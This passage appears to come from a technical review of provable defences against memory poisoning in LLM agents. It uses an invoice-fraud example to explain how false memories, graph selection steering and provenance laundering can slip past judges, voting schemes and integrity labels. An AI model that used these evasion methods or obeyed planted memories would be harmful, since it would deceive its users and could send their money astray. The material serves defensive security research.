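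P(false alarm, given a clean batch) ≤ α + 1/(N + 1).

For α = 0.05 and N = 30, this is about 8.2%.

The bound does not guarantee that the judge will catch any attacks. A judge that never flags anything satisfies it, just as a filter that rejects everything satisfies a guarantee against poisoning. This happened with Mistral-7B, whose scores were so close to 1 that the threshold also rose to 1, and the judge alone caught no poisoned batches.

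The bound also doesn't cover the first stage, which raises its own false alarms. In the abstract of *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das describe the system as within the 8.2% bound, but the conference slides give an average false alarm rate of 9.6% for the whole system and 12.2% on Llama-70B. These figures include alarms that the theorem doesn't cover, so they don't refute it. If the first stage flagged 5% of clean batches, as its threshold is meant to, the combined limit would be about 13%.

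The 8.2% is also an average over possible calibration sets and batches, so a particular installation can do worse. The false alarm rate exceeded the researchers' 10% target in 23 of the 48 combinations of model, retriever and dataset tested. Exchangeability can also fail if, for example, the company switches to a new type of invoice, because the judge may then score clean batches differently from those used to set the threshold.

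Measuring false alarms on ordinary traffic is therefore important. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) corrects an earlier false alarm rate that came from poisoned sessions in which the agent had not leaked data. On ordinary sessions, the detector flagged any agent that recalled a memory and then sent a message, such as one that looked up a deadline and emailed its team. The harmful and harmless cases differ only in the recipient's address, which the detector ignores by design.

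False-positive rates per memory and per batch are not directly comparable. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran a model judge over memories retrieved from harmless conversations. The judge dropped 2.2% of the memories, but each question drew on ten of them, so 14.9% of questions lost at least one. MemShield's 9.6% rate is per batch, so it raises a false alarm on roughly one clean request in ten. If one batch in 1,000 were poisoned, there would be about 96 false alarms for every poisoned batch.

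MemShield's detection rates are measured and come with no guarantee. The full system caught 99% of poisoned batches, compared with 38% for the judge alone. Deshmukh and colleagues report detection rates of 73% and 87% when attackers disguised one sign of coordination, depending on the sign, and 47% when they disguised all three. The threat model also requires at least two poisoned entries in the batch, so it excludes the invoice attack, which needs only one note.

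## Guarantees that limit how much a bounded attacker can matter

A defence may not need to tell identical emails apart, which no filter can do. If the attacker controls only a small share of what the agent remembers, the software can combine many memories so that a small share rarely decides the result. Every proof of this kind needs a limit on the attacker, such as a maximum number of entries or identities, and the guarantee applies only if the attacker stays within that limit.

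In 1988, Kearns and Li studied programs that learn from examples when an adversary can replace each example with probability β. They proved that for all but trivial tasks, no program can guarantee an error rate below ε if β is ε/(1 + ε) or more. Suppose 10% of a company's invoices come from Harlow Paper, and a program has to learn from past cases whether to approve them. An attacker who controls 1 in 11 cases always shows a Harlow invoice with the wrong decision. Genuine Harlow cases make up 10% of the other 10/11, which is also 1 in 11 of all cases. Right and wrong decisions on Harlow invoices therefore appear equally often, so the program can't learn which is right.

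Below such limits, voting can help. A partition-and-vote defence splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and returns the most common answer, so one bad example can change only one vote. If the winning answer leads by seven votes, the attacker has to change at least four, because each changed vote cuts the lead by at most two.

RobustRAG applies the same principle to documents that a model retrieves. The model answers from each group of passages separately, and the software combines the answers. According to Sharma, this gives a proven minimum answer quality when at most a stated number of the retrieved passages are malicious. ReliabilityRAG builds on it by looking for the largest set of documents in which no two contradict each other. Both defences assume a fixed collection indexed before any questions arrive, whereas an agent's memory keeps growing, partly from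 text the attacker sends.

### Signed entries and random samples

SMSR (Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval) is Sharma's defence for a growing store. Its security definition has two numbers. A system is (t, δ)-secure if, for every attacker who adds at most t entries,

P(the agent's response is malicious) ≤ δ.

A response is malicious if it makes a false claim that the attacker chose in advance. This defines corruption by its outcome, and it covers one response to one query.

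The first part of SMSR deals with attackers who write directly to the database. A server uses HMAC-SHA256 and a secret key to compute a tag for each legitimate entry from its content, session and time of writing. The retriever ignores entries without a valid tag, and an attacker without the key has at most a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of guessing one. In tests with untagged entries, the attack success rate fell from 93–100% to zero.

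Tags don't stop the invoice fraudster, because the agent writes the false note itself and the server signs it. A valid tag shows that an entry passed through the server, but not that it is true. An attacker with database access could also copy an old signed note, tag included, and the copy would pass the check. Copies of the note with Harlow's closed account number might then outnumber the note with the current one.

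The second part deals with poisoned entries that have valid tags. It works as follows:

1. The software retrieves the m signed entries most similar to the query.
2. It draws k of them at random, and the model answers using only those. It repeats this n times, with a new sample each time.
3. A model judge labels each answer correct, malicious or neither.
4. The software returns the first answer that has the most common label.

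### Deriving the certificate

Suppose t of the m retrieved entries are poisoned. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, the probability that a sample contains no poison is

p = C(m − t, k) / C(m, k).

Sharma assumes the worst about the model, which is that it gives the attacker's answer whenever its sample contains a poisoned entry. Malicious answers can then form a majority only if more than half of the samples contain poison. The samples are independent, so for n = 5 the probability of this is

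δ = C(5, 3)(1 − p)³p² + C(5, 4)(1 − p)⁴p + (1 − p)⁵.

With 20 retrieved entries and samples of five, each entry has a 5/20 chance of being in a given sample. If one entry is poisoned, p is 0.75 and δ = 0.0879 + 0.0146 + 0.0010, or about 0.104. The table also covers larger attacks and a smaller store that began with ten legitimate entries.

| Entries retrieved | Poisoned entries | Chance of a clean sample | Proved bound | Measured success |
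|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 75.0% | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| 20 | 2 | 55.3% | 40.2% | Not tested |
| 20 | 3 | 39.9% | 68.4% | Not tested |
| 11 | 1 | 54.5% | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| 12 | 2 | 31.8% | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| 13 | 3 | 19.6% | 94.5% | 92.7% |

Each measured rate comes from 450 trials on invented company policies, such as how large an expense needs approval. The 8.0% rate is consistent with the bound, although its 95% confidence interval, 5.8% to 10.9%, extends slightly above the bound. Without a defence, the same kind of attack succeeded 93% of the time. If the model follows the poison equally often in the samples that contain it, malicious answers should win about 8.6% of votes, which is close to the measured 8.0%.

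In those trials, Sharma placed the poison directly in the store. In a further 150 trials, the attacker only talked to the agent, which wrote and signed the poisoned entry itself. SMSR reduced the attack's success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%. These trials are better evidence about realistic attacks, but they still cover only one poisoned entry in a store with 20 legitimate ones.

SMSR's samples overlap, so one poisoned entry can appear in several of them. Separate groups, as in RobustRAG, avoid this. If the software splits 20 entries at random into five groups of four and runs the model once on each, two poisoned entries can reach at most two groups, so they can never produce a majority. With overlapping samples of four, they could do so 26% of the time. Sharma prefers overlapping samples because a persistent attacker could plant an entry in every group. Overlapping samples also do better against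 larger attacks, although neither method then offers much of a guarantee. With four poisoned entries, the bound on the chance of a poisoned majority is 72% for samples and 86% for groups.

### What the vote counts

Voting on the exact wording of answers can let a minority win. Suppose two samples contain the false note about Harlow, and both produce the answer "The account ends in 9999." The three clean samples produce "I have no record of that", "I couldn't find an account number" and "Please check with accounts." The false answer wins with two votes because each of the others has only one. Sharma calls this the consistent minority effect. In one run of 15 scenarios, the attack succeeded in 93.3% when the software compared wording and 13.3% when it compared the judge's labels for the same answers. That run overstates the benefit of labels, since the attack succeeded in 37.8% of 450 trials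 with labels.

Using labels creates a harder problem, because something has to decide which answers are malicious. Sharma writes the judge as J(r, q), a function of the response and the query alone. Each test scenario came with a correct answer and a malicious one, but Sharma does not say whether the judge was given them. A second model agreed with the judge on 97.6% of 84 answers. If both models had the correct answers, high agreement is unsurprising and is weak evidence of how well a judge would do without those answers. In real use, nobody can supply the correct answer. If the judge had Harlow's account number, the agent could get it from the judge and would not need its memory.

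Suppose the judge can't tell malicious answers from correct ones and labels every plausible answer correct. All five answers then have the winning label, and SMSR returns the first. With one poisoned entry among 20, the first sample contains it 25% of the time, so the attack can succeed more than twice as often as the 10.4% bound allows. A judge that always recognised malicious answers would make the vote unnecessary, because the software could discard them. Under SMSR's rule, however, the software returns a malicious answer if "malicious" is the most common label.

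A smaller mismatch is that the theorem concerns majorities, while the procedure picks the most common of three labels. Two malicious answers can tie with two correct ones when the fifth is neither. If ties go to the attacker, two contaminated samples may be enough for the attack to succeed. With one poisoned entry, the probability of at least two contaminated samples is 36.7%.

Both problems could plausibly be fixed. The judge could be asked only whether two answers make the same claim, which does not require knowing the truth, and the software could withhold an answer unless one claim has a majority. Different wordings of "I have no record" would then count as the same claim. The 10.4% bound would hold as long as the judge grouped answers correctly and the clean samples did not produce the false claim. For an agent that acts, the software would also have to compare proposed payments before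 making any of them, since otherwise it could pay the same invoice five times.

### An attacker who keeps adding entries

Here, t is the number of poisoned entries in the retrieved set, regardless of how long the attacker took to plant them. If an attacker adds one a week, the bound is 10.4% in the first week, 40.2% in the second and 68.4% in the third. An attacker who can send ten emails, like the one described earlier for the invoice agent, might plant ten entries. If all ten are among the 20 retrieved, the bound exceeds 99.99%.

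Running the model more times helps only while most samples are clean. Seven runs instead of five reduce the bound for one poisoned entry from 10.4% to 7.1%, but raise it for three poisoned entries from 68.4% to 71.2%, because most samples then contain poison and a larger vote is more likely to follow that majority. Retrieving more entries does help. Keeping the bound at or below 10% with five runs requires retrieving 21 entries for one poisoned entry, 39 for two and 57 for three. Sharma's rule of thumb is about 19 retrieved entries for each poisoned one, or around 190 for ten.

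This dilution affects genuine entries too. Suppose only one note contains Harlow's correct account number. If that note is one of 20 retrieved entries, it appears in most of the five samples only 10.4% of the time, so the agent will usually have no answer. With 190 retrieved entries, any one sample contains the note less than 3% of the time. In a small test, Sharma found that SMSR reduced correct answers to ordinary questions only from 90% to 85%, so most of those questions, unlike many about supplier account numbers, probably did not depend on a single entry.

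To keep t small, Sharma suggests limiting how much each user can write, rejecting near-duplicates, and keeping logs to trace and remove poisoned entries. A daily quota slows a patient attacker but doesn't limit the total they can write over time. It also assumes one account per attacker, while Deshmukh and colleagues consider attackers who control several. A near-duplicate filter could block Harlow's genuine correction, which would closely resemble the old note.

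The bound applies to each query separately. If the clerk pays Harlow ten times and the software draws new samples each time, the chance that poison reaches a majority of the samples for at least one payment is about 66%, even with a single poisoned entry. A company that wants to avoid any loss therefore needs a δ much smaller than 10.4%.

### Limiting a writer's influence on a graph

SMSR limits the effect of false entries, but an attacker may instead change which genuine entries the agent reads, as in the earlier case of Harlow's closed account. *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) calls this selection steering and studies it in graph memories that several parties can write to.

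A graph memory links records, such as notes and conversation turns, to the people and things they mention. One widely used system, HippoRAG2, ranks records with Personalized PageRank, which models a walker who starts at the entities named in a query, such as Harlow Paper, and follows links at random. At each step, the walker returns to the start with probability α. A record's score is the share of time the walker spends there, and the agent reads the records with the highest scores. An attacker can raise the score of the note about Harlow's closed account by adding links from Harlow to it, and checking who wrote the note does not reveal the attack.

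Whether the attack works depends on how much score the new links can move. Let π(s) be the score of starting entity s and d(s) the total weight of its existing links. New links of weight W from the starting entities to one record move roughly

κ = (1 − α) × the sum over s of π(s) × W/(W + d(s)).

In one test question, four starting entities had scores of about 0.001 and link weights of 3, and a fifth had a score of 0.012 and a weight of 20. With α = 0.5 and W = 1, κ is 0.5 × (4 × 0.001/4 + 0.012/21), or about 0.00079. The wrong record was 0.00076 short of the last selected record, so the formula predicted that five links would be enough. When Fei and colleagues added them, the wrong record entered the top five.

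Their security property, selection integrity, compares scores before and after a write by an attacker U. Let S and S′ be the total scores, before and after, of U's own records that the write touches. The property holds if, for some constant c and every write by U,

total change in the scores of records U does not own ≤ c(S + S′).

If U adds links that touch none of its own records, S and S′ are zero and nobody else's scores must change. When the software selects records for another user, it therefore ignores any of U's links that don't touch one of U's records. It also stops U's records from altering where the walk begins. Fei and colleagues prove that this own-records rule gives PageRank selection integrity with c = 2/α.

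The constant comes from following the walks before and after the write together. They stay identical until one enters a record that U controls. A record's score is α times the expected number of visits before the walker stops, so the chance of entering U's records is at most S/α in one walk and S′/α in the other. Once the walks separate, their scores can differ by at most 2 in total. Adding the two chances and multiplying by 2 gives (2/α)(S + S′), or 4(S + S′) when α = 0.5.

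This limit on influence is proportional to the attacker's own score, which the attacker can increase by writing more. It may also be too loose to protect a close ranking. In the test question above, the theorem rules out an unseen swap between other people's records only if S + S′ is below about 0.00019, and the starting entities have far more score than that to pass on. An attacker who knows the rule can attach many records to those entities, so that the walker keeps moving between those records and the entities and reaches fewer of the victim's records. On a memory of two-person conversations, Fei and colleagues calculated that this could push the correct record out for at most 9.7% of queries. In 2.4%, the victim would see none of the attacker's records, so nothing would point to the cause. They prove that no filter can remove this effect while keeping the links between the attacker's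 records and the entities they mention at full weight.

In tests on the same memory, under an attack that directed links at one wrong record, the correct record stayed in the top five for 50% of questions without a defence and 59% with the rule, which is about the rate without an attack. The rule did not reduce the share of relevant records retrieved in normal use, whereas refusing all of the other person's writes reduced it by 17.9 percentage points. Discarding any selected record within two links of a suspicious one kept the correct record for only 17% of questions, which is worse than no defence, because the attacker can make links end next to the victim's records.

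For other ways of ranking, the evidence is only experimental. Zep's Graphiti can rank facts by how often people mention them, so an attacker can promote the victim's own less relevant facts by submitting them again. This made 70% of 66 previously correct answers wrong. When the software ignored the repeated mentions, only one answer stayed wrong.

Selection integrity does not stop an agent from reading a false record under the attacker's name. It also depends on knowing who wrote each link, and Fei and colleagues leave the case of an attacker with many identities to future work.

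### Counting identities in a shared memory

PerMIT relies on personal confirmation in its single-user version, but it counts identities directly when users share memories. After a user publishes an entry, other users accept or reject it when their agents need it. Once N identities have accepted identical text for a particular tool, the entry becomes "community-confirmed", and later users can skip the check. A valid rejection freezes this process and sends the entry to a panel of up to k later users. The entry survives if m of them accept it.

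Jiang and colleagues bound the probability that a poisoned entry becomes community-confirmed in one attempt. The attacker controls at most f identities, of which at most f_s can ever sit on panels. Each honest reviewer rejects the poison with probability at least q₁ before a dispute and q₂ on a panel. The bound is

B = (1 − q₁)^(N − f) + P(X ≥ m − f_s),

where X is the number of acceptances from k − f_s honest panellists who each accept with probability 1 − q₂:

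P(X ≥ m − f_s) = the sum from h = m − f_s to k − f_s of C(k − f_s, h)(1 − q₂)^h q₂^(k − f_s − h).

The two terms correspond to the two ways an attack can succeed. Either every honest reviewer needed to reach N misses the poison, or someone rejects it and the panel overrules them.

The paper's example uses N = 10, f = 2, k = 31, m = 20 and f_s = 1, with both catch rates at 60%. Without a dispute, the poison survives only if at least eight honest reviewers miss it, which has a probability of at most 0.4⁸, or 0.07%. After a dispute, at least 19 of 30 honest panellists have to accept it, which has a probability of at most 0.83%. The two bounds add up to 0.896%. Raising N cannot bring the total below the panel's 0.83%. A stricter panel could, but it would also remove more genuine entries. With the current settings, if honest panellists accept a genuine entry 90% of the time, the probability that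 the panel wrongly removes it is at most about 0.009%, even when the attacker votes against it.

The bound holds no matter how many users see the entry, but it covers only one attempt. Rewording an entry counts as a new attempt with a new set of reviewers. If each of the attacker's two identities can submit five entries per period, the theorem allows for up to 20 attempts, and the combined limit is 17.9%.

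Correlated mistakes are a greater danger. The proof requires q₁ and q₂ to be minimum catch rates for any honest reviewer the attacker can reach, given everything that has already happened, including earlier reviewers' mistakes. It does not require reviewers to err independently. An average catch rate of 60% is not enough to meet this requirement. Suppose all the reviewers use the same model, which always misses the same 5% of poisoned entries and catches each of the others 63% of the time. The average is still about 60%, but at least 5% of poisoned entries become community-confirmed, more than five times the 0.896% limit, and raising N cannot bring that share below 5%. An attacker who can practise on the same model could find entries it always misses and submit only those.

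Jiang and colleagues found in simulations that correlated verdicts increase the risk of both confirming poison and removing genuine entries, and they recommend using reviewers from different models and users. The five billion simulated attempts used preset catch rates, so the simulations test the voting procedure rather than the reviewers. In a live test, none of 12 injected entries became community-confirmed, which is consistent with a true rate as high as 22%. A single model family did all the reviewing within each community. The injections were direct attacks, and the researchers leave a search for entries that fool live reviewers to future work.

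The limit on identities covers the whole life of the system, so someone also has to control how many identities any one party can ever obtain. With nine identities, the attacker needs only one honest reviewer to make a mistake, and the first term rises to 40%. With ten, the attacker can confirm the entry alone unless an honest reviewer rejects it first.

The invoice fraudster may not need an identity, because an honest clerk who believes the email can publish Harlow's false account number for other companies to use. The 0.896% bound still applies to each such attempt if reviewers meet the assumed catch rates, but the attempt does not count toward Jiang and colleagues' limit on the attacker's submissions. The number of attempts then depends on how many honest users the fraudster can deceive.

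## Guarantees from labels that record where a memory came from

A limit on the attacker's share of memory gives little protection when a single note can determine a payment. But clever wording can't change the fact that the false note about Harlow Paper came from an email. Software can record this in an integrity label, which marks how far to trust the source of some data, and then prevent data with a low label from determining where money goes. Computer scientists worked out the basic rules for such labels in the 1970s. The new difficulty is keeping the right label on a note after a language model has rewritten it.

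### Integrity levels and lattices

Biba proposed the best-known rule in 1977. Every program and file has an integrity level. A program may read only from files at its own level or higher, and write only to files at its own level or lower. If a program copies data from file A to file B, B's level is no higher than the program's, which is no higher than A's. The same is true of each further copy, so no chain of copies can raise the data's level.

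Biba also considered a version in which a program may read anything, but its level drops to that of the least trusted file it has read. This suits a language model, since one dubious email in the context could influence everything the model does next. The drawback is that the level stays down until someone restarts the program, so the program can lose the right to change files it needs. Restarting an agent with persistent memory may not help, because retrieving a note based on the email would lower the level again.

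Denning had put such rules in a more general form in 1976. The labels form a lattice, an ordered set in which any two labels have a lowest label above both and a highest label below both, so the software can always label a combination. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, give each value a confidentiality level c and an integrity level i. If the levels form a simple ranking, a value that depends on two others has the label

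(max(c₁, c₂), min(i₁, i₂)).

Data that combines two inputs is as secret as the more secret input and as trustworthy as the less trusted one. A payment instruction that combines a clerk's request with an account number from an email is therefore only as trustworthy as the email.

### Exceptions to the rule

Like strict noninterference, Biba's rule would stop the invoice agent from acting on a supplier's genuine email. Practical systems therefore allow endorsement, which raises the integrity of a particular piece of data. Declassification is the equivalent for secrets. Cecchetti points out in a doctoral dissertation that traditional integrity guarantees hold only in systems without endorsement. Askarov and Myers (2011) write in *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* that defining what security remains when endorsement is allowed is a continuing challenge.

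In *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic discuss the danger that a declassification mechanism releases something its designers never meant to release. Robust declassification limits what an attacker can gain from this. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real–Ideal Paradigm* (2026) informally describes the property as ensuring that an attacker who interferes with the system can learn no more than one who only watches. Robust declassification compares four runs, one for each combination of two secrets and two attacks, whereas noninterference compares two. If the attacker can't tell the secrets apart using the first attack, the second attack must not let them do so either.

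Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, added a matching rule for integrity called transparent endorsement, which lets a system endorse data only if whoever supplied it could have read it. One of their examples is a sealed-bid auction in which Bob can't read Alice's bid but can submit "Alice's bid plus one". If the auctioneer endorses that bid, Bob wins with a number he has never seen. Nonmalleable information flow combines the two rules, and Cecchetti and colleagues prove that their programming language enforces it. They also prove that if changing an untrusted input changes any trusted data, the program must have endorsed something that came from that input, so a reviewer can concentrate on the endorsements.

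These rules still allow unwise endorsements. The fraudster knows the account number in the email, so endorsing the number is transparent, and a clerk who approves it breaks no rule. An agent therefore also needs a policy on who may endorse what.

### From one session to the next

CaMeL and FIDES, two defences from 2025, apply labels to agents within a session. As Girrens and Wang describe it, FIDES gives the model's current context a label that combines the labels of everything in it. Before each tool call, the software checks this label and the labels of the call's arguments against the tool's policy. Once the fraudster's email is in the context, the context has low integrity, so a policy that requires high integrity blocks the payment.

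CaMeL separates planning from reading. One model turns the clerk's request into a program and never sees what the tools return. A second model, which can't call tools, extracts details such as account numbers from untrusted text. Each value carries a record of its origin and of who may receive it, and each tool has its own policy. The payment tool might accept only an account number that came from the clerk. This allows finer rules than a ranking of levels, but the guarantee depends on someone writing every policy correctly.

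Suppose an agent with either defence stores Harlow's new number and the session ends. If the store keeps the text without the label, nothing marks the number as untrusted three weeks later. Storing the label is easy, but labelling what the agent writes is harder, because a summary doesn't show which of the texts in the context influenced it. The software also has to protect labels from tampering and prevent an approval for one payment from authorising a different one later.

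### Tracing an entry to its sources

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, record which earlier entries were in the context when the agent wrote a new one, and how strongly each influenced it. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted entries to 3 for outside sources, so larger numbers mean less trust. Let w(p, c) be the influence of entry p on new entry c, from 0 to 1. The level of c is

trust(c) = the largest trust(p) among entries p with w(p, c) > τ,

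where τ is a threshold. Ouyang and Hou prove that if a chain starts with an untrusted entry (level 2 or 3) and every link exceeds τ, the last entry is untrusted too. The proof takes one link at a time, since an untrusted entry with a strong link gives the next entry a level of at least 2.

The theorem takes the influence scores as given. In the simplest setting, which the main results use, everything in the context counts fully (w = 1). Any note written after the agent reads the fraudster's email inherits the email's label, but many harmless notes may inherit it too. A language model can judge the influence instead, although its scores may fall as the text gets further from the source. If the first rewrite scores 0.9 and each later one scores 0.7 times the one before, the fifth scores about 0.22, which is below τ = 0.3, so it loses the email's label.

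When no link exceeds τ, the software labels the entry trusted. Ouyang and Hou call this choice conservative because it doesn't invent an untrusted ancestor, but it is the dangerous default for payments. In their tests of attackers who know the system, one attack succeeded when the entry had no recorded source, and another succeeded when the untrusted source scored 0.2 and τ was 0.3. Stricter settings stopped both. One of them refuses sensitive actions based on memories with no recorded source, and it also blocked a legitimate instruction the user had saved directly.

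Most of these tests are scripted, so they check the mechanism but provide little evidence of how often an attack would work on a real model. In a small live test, an undefended agent running gpt-5.3-codex made the harmful tool call in 5 of 20 trials. With MemLineage, the agent never made the call, but that result is consistent with a true rate of up to 16%.

### The least trusted source

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, use no influence scores. Their Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF) ranks sources in the order

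unknown < external < trusted tool < user history < user confirmed < system.

If a claim q in a memory rests on observations o₁, …, oₙ, then

authority(q) ≤ the lowest authority among o₁, …, oₙ.

Non-amplification means that a summary may preserve information but can't raise a claim's authority unless the platform has recorded an approval for the same user, target, type of risk and scope. Purchases, credential changes and other actions with outside effects need "user confirmed" authority, while reading needs only "external" authority. If the agent's note describes the fraudster's account as part of the clerk's usual routine, the claim still has only external authority, because the gate checks the platform's record rather than the note's wording.

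The gate still has to find the memories behind a payment. It uses memory identifiers if the agent supplies them, and otherwise searches for stored records that match the account number. If the match is ambiguous, the gate uses the least trusted candidate. This is cautious, but it may let an outsider block a legitimate payment. For example, an email that repeats Harlow's genuine account number could produce an untrusted match, even though the clerk confirmed that account long ago.

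Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 93% of synthetic cases when Qwen2.5-14B wrote the memories. PPMF blocked all the unauthorised high-risk actions in the evaluation. Xu and colleagues state that this result depends on correct records of sources, confirmations and risks. Their main threat model also excludes an attacker who tricks a real user into confirming.

### Checking the whole plan first

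SPA fixes the plan before any tool runs, so there is no need to guess what influenced an action. For each request, a model writes a complete plan in a restricted language, and a checker tracks the labels through the plan. The model receives descriptions of stored items, such as "supplier account details", but not their contents or the results of tool calls.

When the clerk asks the agent to pay Harlow, it might plan to retrieve the stored account details and pass them to the payment tool. Retrieval restores the email's low integrity label, so the checker rejects the plan. An action also inherits the labels of the data used to decide whether to take it. For example, if the agent is to pay only when an email says the paper has arrived, the payment inherits that email's label even if the clerk typed the account number.

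SPA can mislabel values that the planning model writes into the plan. It gives them the label of the user's request, assuming that the model has seen only trusted input. In the main mode, though, the model also reads tool descriptions, which an attacker can control under the threat model. A malicious description might lead the model to write the attacker's account number into the plan with the user's label. A second mode hides the descriptions, but about three quarters of runs in that mode failed because the software couldn't match the plan to the installed tools.

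The checks also reduced success on ordinary tasks, from 53.0% to 29.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, and from 62.5% to 35.3% on a version with several requests per task. The attack success rate fell from 0.4% to 0.0% on the first benchmark and from 0.3% to 0.2% on the second. Because attacks rarely succeeded even without the checks, the experiment measures the lost usefulness much better than the added protection. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their attack only weakly tests delayed poisoning. They suggest limited endorsement as a way to recover some of the lost usefulness.

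### TMA-NM and its rule for acting

Louck's TMA-NM, from June 2026, labels each memory with one of four origins (user, trusted tool, agent or untrusted external), based on the channel it arrived through and never on its text. Entries from the user or a trusted tool may support a consequential action, such as making a payment, changing settings or sending data. The agent's own notes may inform its work but may not support such an action. Untrusted entries have no authority, but the agent may mention them along with their source.

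In the invoice case, the three laundering routes that Louck tested would work like this:

- **Self-summary:** The agent reads the email and writes its own note, "Harlow's account ends in 9999."
- **Trusted-tool echo:** The agent passes the number to a trusted tool, which returns it.
- **Manufactured corroboration:** The fraudster sends the same number from a second address.

Let D(x) be the label that a defence gives item x, in the order untrusted < agent < trusted. The defence is malleable if, for some x and some sequence t of laundering steps,

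D(t(x)) > D(x).

TMA-NM is meant to prevent any such rise in trust. A summary of untrusted text stays untrusted, a tool's output is no more trusted than the data passed into the call, and repeated untrusted claims don't count as confirmation. Non-malleability alone doesn't make an agent secure. The initial labels also have to be correct, since a defence that labels everything trusted is non-malleable too.

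Before a consequential action, the software takes the value that matters for security, here the account number, and applies this rule:

1. If no retrieved untrusted memory supports the value, allow the action.
2. If at least two independent trusted sources support it, allow the action.
3. If the user has just authorised this exact action, allow it once.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

Sources count as independent only if they have separate identities and administrators and don't draw on the same data. The user's authorisation covers one tool, one account number and one amount, so an attacker can't reuse it for another payment.

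Under this rule, the agent's note about Harlow inherits the email's untrusted label. Three weeks later, when the agent proposes paying the account ending in 9999, the software traces that number to the note and holds the payment until the clerk authorises it. If Harlow really has moved, and both the company's supplier register and the bank's confirmation service list the new account, the payment goes ahead without asking the clerk.

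### What the three theorems prove

Louck described the system in the specification language TLA⁺ and used a program called TLC to examine every state the model can reach. The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two trusted sources. Its security property is that no untrusted item authorises a consequential action unless two independent trusted sources support it or the user has freshly authorised the action.

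- **T1:** A gate that decides from content, or from a record of derivation that rewriting can erase, can violate the property. TLC finds a short sequence in which the agent stores untrusted text, paraphrases it and acts on it.
- **T2:** If the software doesn't fix the origin when it writes an entry, the model can again reach a violation. Louck concludes that fixing the origin at that point is necessary within the model.
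- **T3:** With the full rule, the property holds in all 3,270 reachable states.

The counterexamples for T1 and T2 are convincing for the gates in the model, but the theorems are worded more broadly. T1 needs an exception for gates that refuse everything. T2 shows that TMA-NM's rule needs origin labels, but not that every defence does. If the clerk has to authorise each payment individually, the property holds without labels. Labels are useful because they reduce how often the software has to ask the clerk.

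T3 follows largely from how Louck built the model. An action can take place only if its condition holds, and Louck states that this condition is "exactly the Security predicate". The remaining task is to check that no other step undoes the protection. Writing uses only empty slots, paraphrasing changes only the text and the derivation record, and raising an item's authority requires two trusted sources. The check is worthwhile because software can have the right rule and still leave a way around it. However, a paraphrase in the model alters an existing item, whose origin stays in place, whereas a real agent writes a new note, and the software has to detect that the email influenced it. The model assumes the software can do this, which is the problem that MemLineage's influence scores are meant to solve.

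The 3,270 states cover only the small model. To extend T3 to any number of memories and sessions, Louck uses an inductive invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. TLC confirmed that every step preserves the condition from any state of the small model that satisfies it, including states the system could never reach. For larger systems, Louck argues by hand that no step depends on the number of slots or sessions. The argument is plausible, but Louck leaves a fully machine-checked proof to future work.

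Louck also presents TMA-NM as an instance of nonmalleable information flow, but the resemblance is loose. For Cecchetti and colleagues, transparent endorsement depends on what the supplier of the data could read. Louck uses the term for a rule that only trusted parties may raise the integrity of data, so that untrusted data can't be used to raise its own integrity. TMA-NM's memory entries have no confidentiality labels, so Cecchetti and colleagues' 2017 theorems don't apply to it.

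### The test on eight models

Louck compared TMA-NM with three kinds of defence and with no defence on eight models from six companies. An attack counted as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's action. The laundering figures are averages over the three routes. The last column shows how often a legitimate action based on unconfirmed outside information went ahead without a question.

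| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack | Unconfirmed legitimate action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Content scoring | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| Single-session labels | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No attack on TMA-NM succeeded in 192 runs on each laundering route, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to 2% per route. Every defence allowed all the legitimate actions that had trusted confirmation. Louck therefore reports full utility for TMA-NM, but this measure does not count the extra questions in the last column. If Harlow's genuine change of bank appears in only one trusted register, the clerk has to approve the payment. Louck has not measured how often two independent sources exist in practice.

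The single-session baseline, modelled on CaMeL and FIDES, treats everything in memory as trusted, so it gives the same results as no defence. Louck justifies this on the grounds that those systems assume clean memory. The comparison shows that labels have to persist across sessions, but it isn't evidence against a version of the baseline that saves them, as SPA does.

The lineage baseline treats an entry as trusted once rewriting has erased its link to an untrusted source. MemLineage's simplest setting keeps a full-strength link to everything in the context, so it might have done better than 47%. In a smaller test on three models, Louck tried a stricter version of the baseline that refuses an action when the record is inconclusive. It cut the success rate of attacks through self-summary from 78% to 0%, but attacks through tool echo still worked 74% of the time. It also refused every legitimate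 action whose origin was unclear. Refusing doubtful actions is not enough to fix such a defence, though keeping the links might help more.

TMA-NM's attack success rate of zero is also partly a result of the benchmark's design, which gives the software the correct origin of each memory. A test with Mem0, which rewrites what it stores, is more informative. Attacks succeeded in 50% of 96 runs without a defence and in none with TMA-NM, while 95 of 96 legitimate actions went ahead in both cases. The software kept the labels in a separate record that Mem0 could not change. The result is good evidence that labels can survive rewriting if the software tracks them outside the text.

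### When a label is wrong or missing

All of Louck's guarantees assume that each channel gives the right label. The prefilled links that Microsoft found would break this assumption by giving a company's words the user's authority.

Trusted tools can cause a similar error. TMA-NM labels a tool's output according to the data passed into the current call, but a tool may also return data saved in an earlier call. Suppose the agent copies the fraudster's number into the company's contact list in the first week and looks up "Harlow Paper" in the fourth. The lookup contains no untrusted data, so if the contact list is an approved tool, the number comes back labeled as trusted. The list of approved tools should therefore exclude any tool that can be written to by an outsider or by an agent acting on an outsider's text.

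Requiring two sources limits the damage if an attacker takes over a trusted one. In Louck's tests, attacks that compromised a single source never succeeded, but those that compromised two independent sources succeeded 67% of the time. Requiring three sources stopped these attacks too. This protection applies only after the software has found an untrusted memory behind the value. In the contact list example, if the agent doesn't also retrieve the original note, the first step of the rule allows the payment without a check for a second source.

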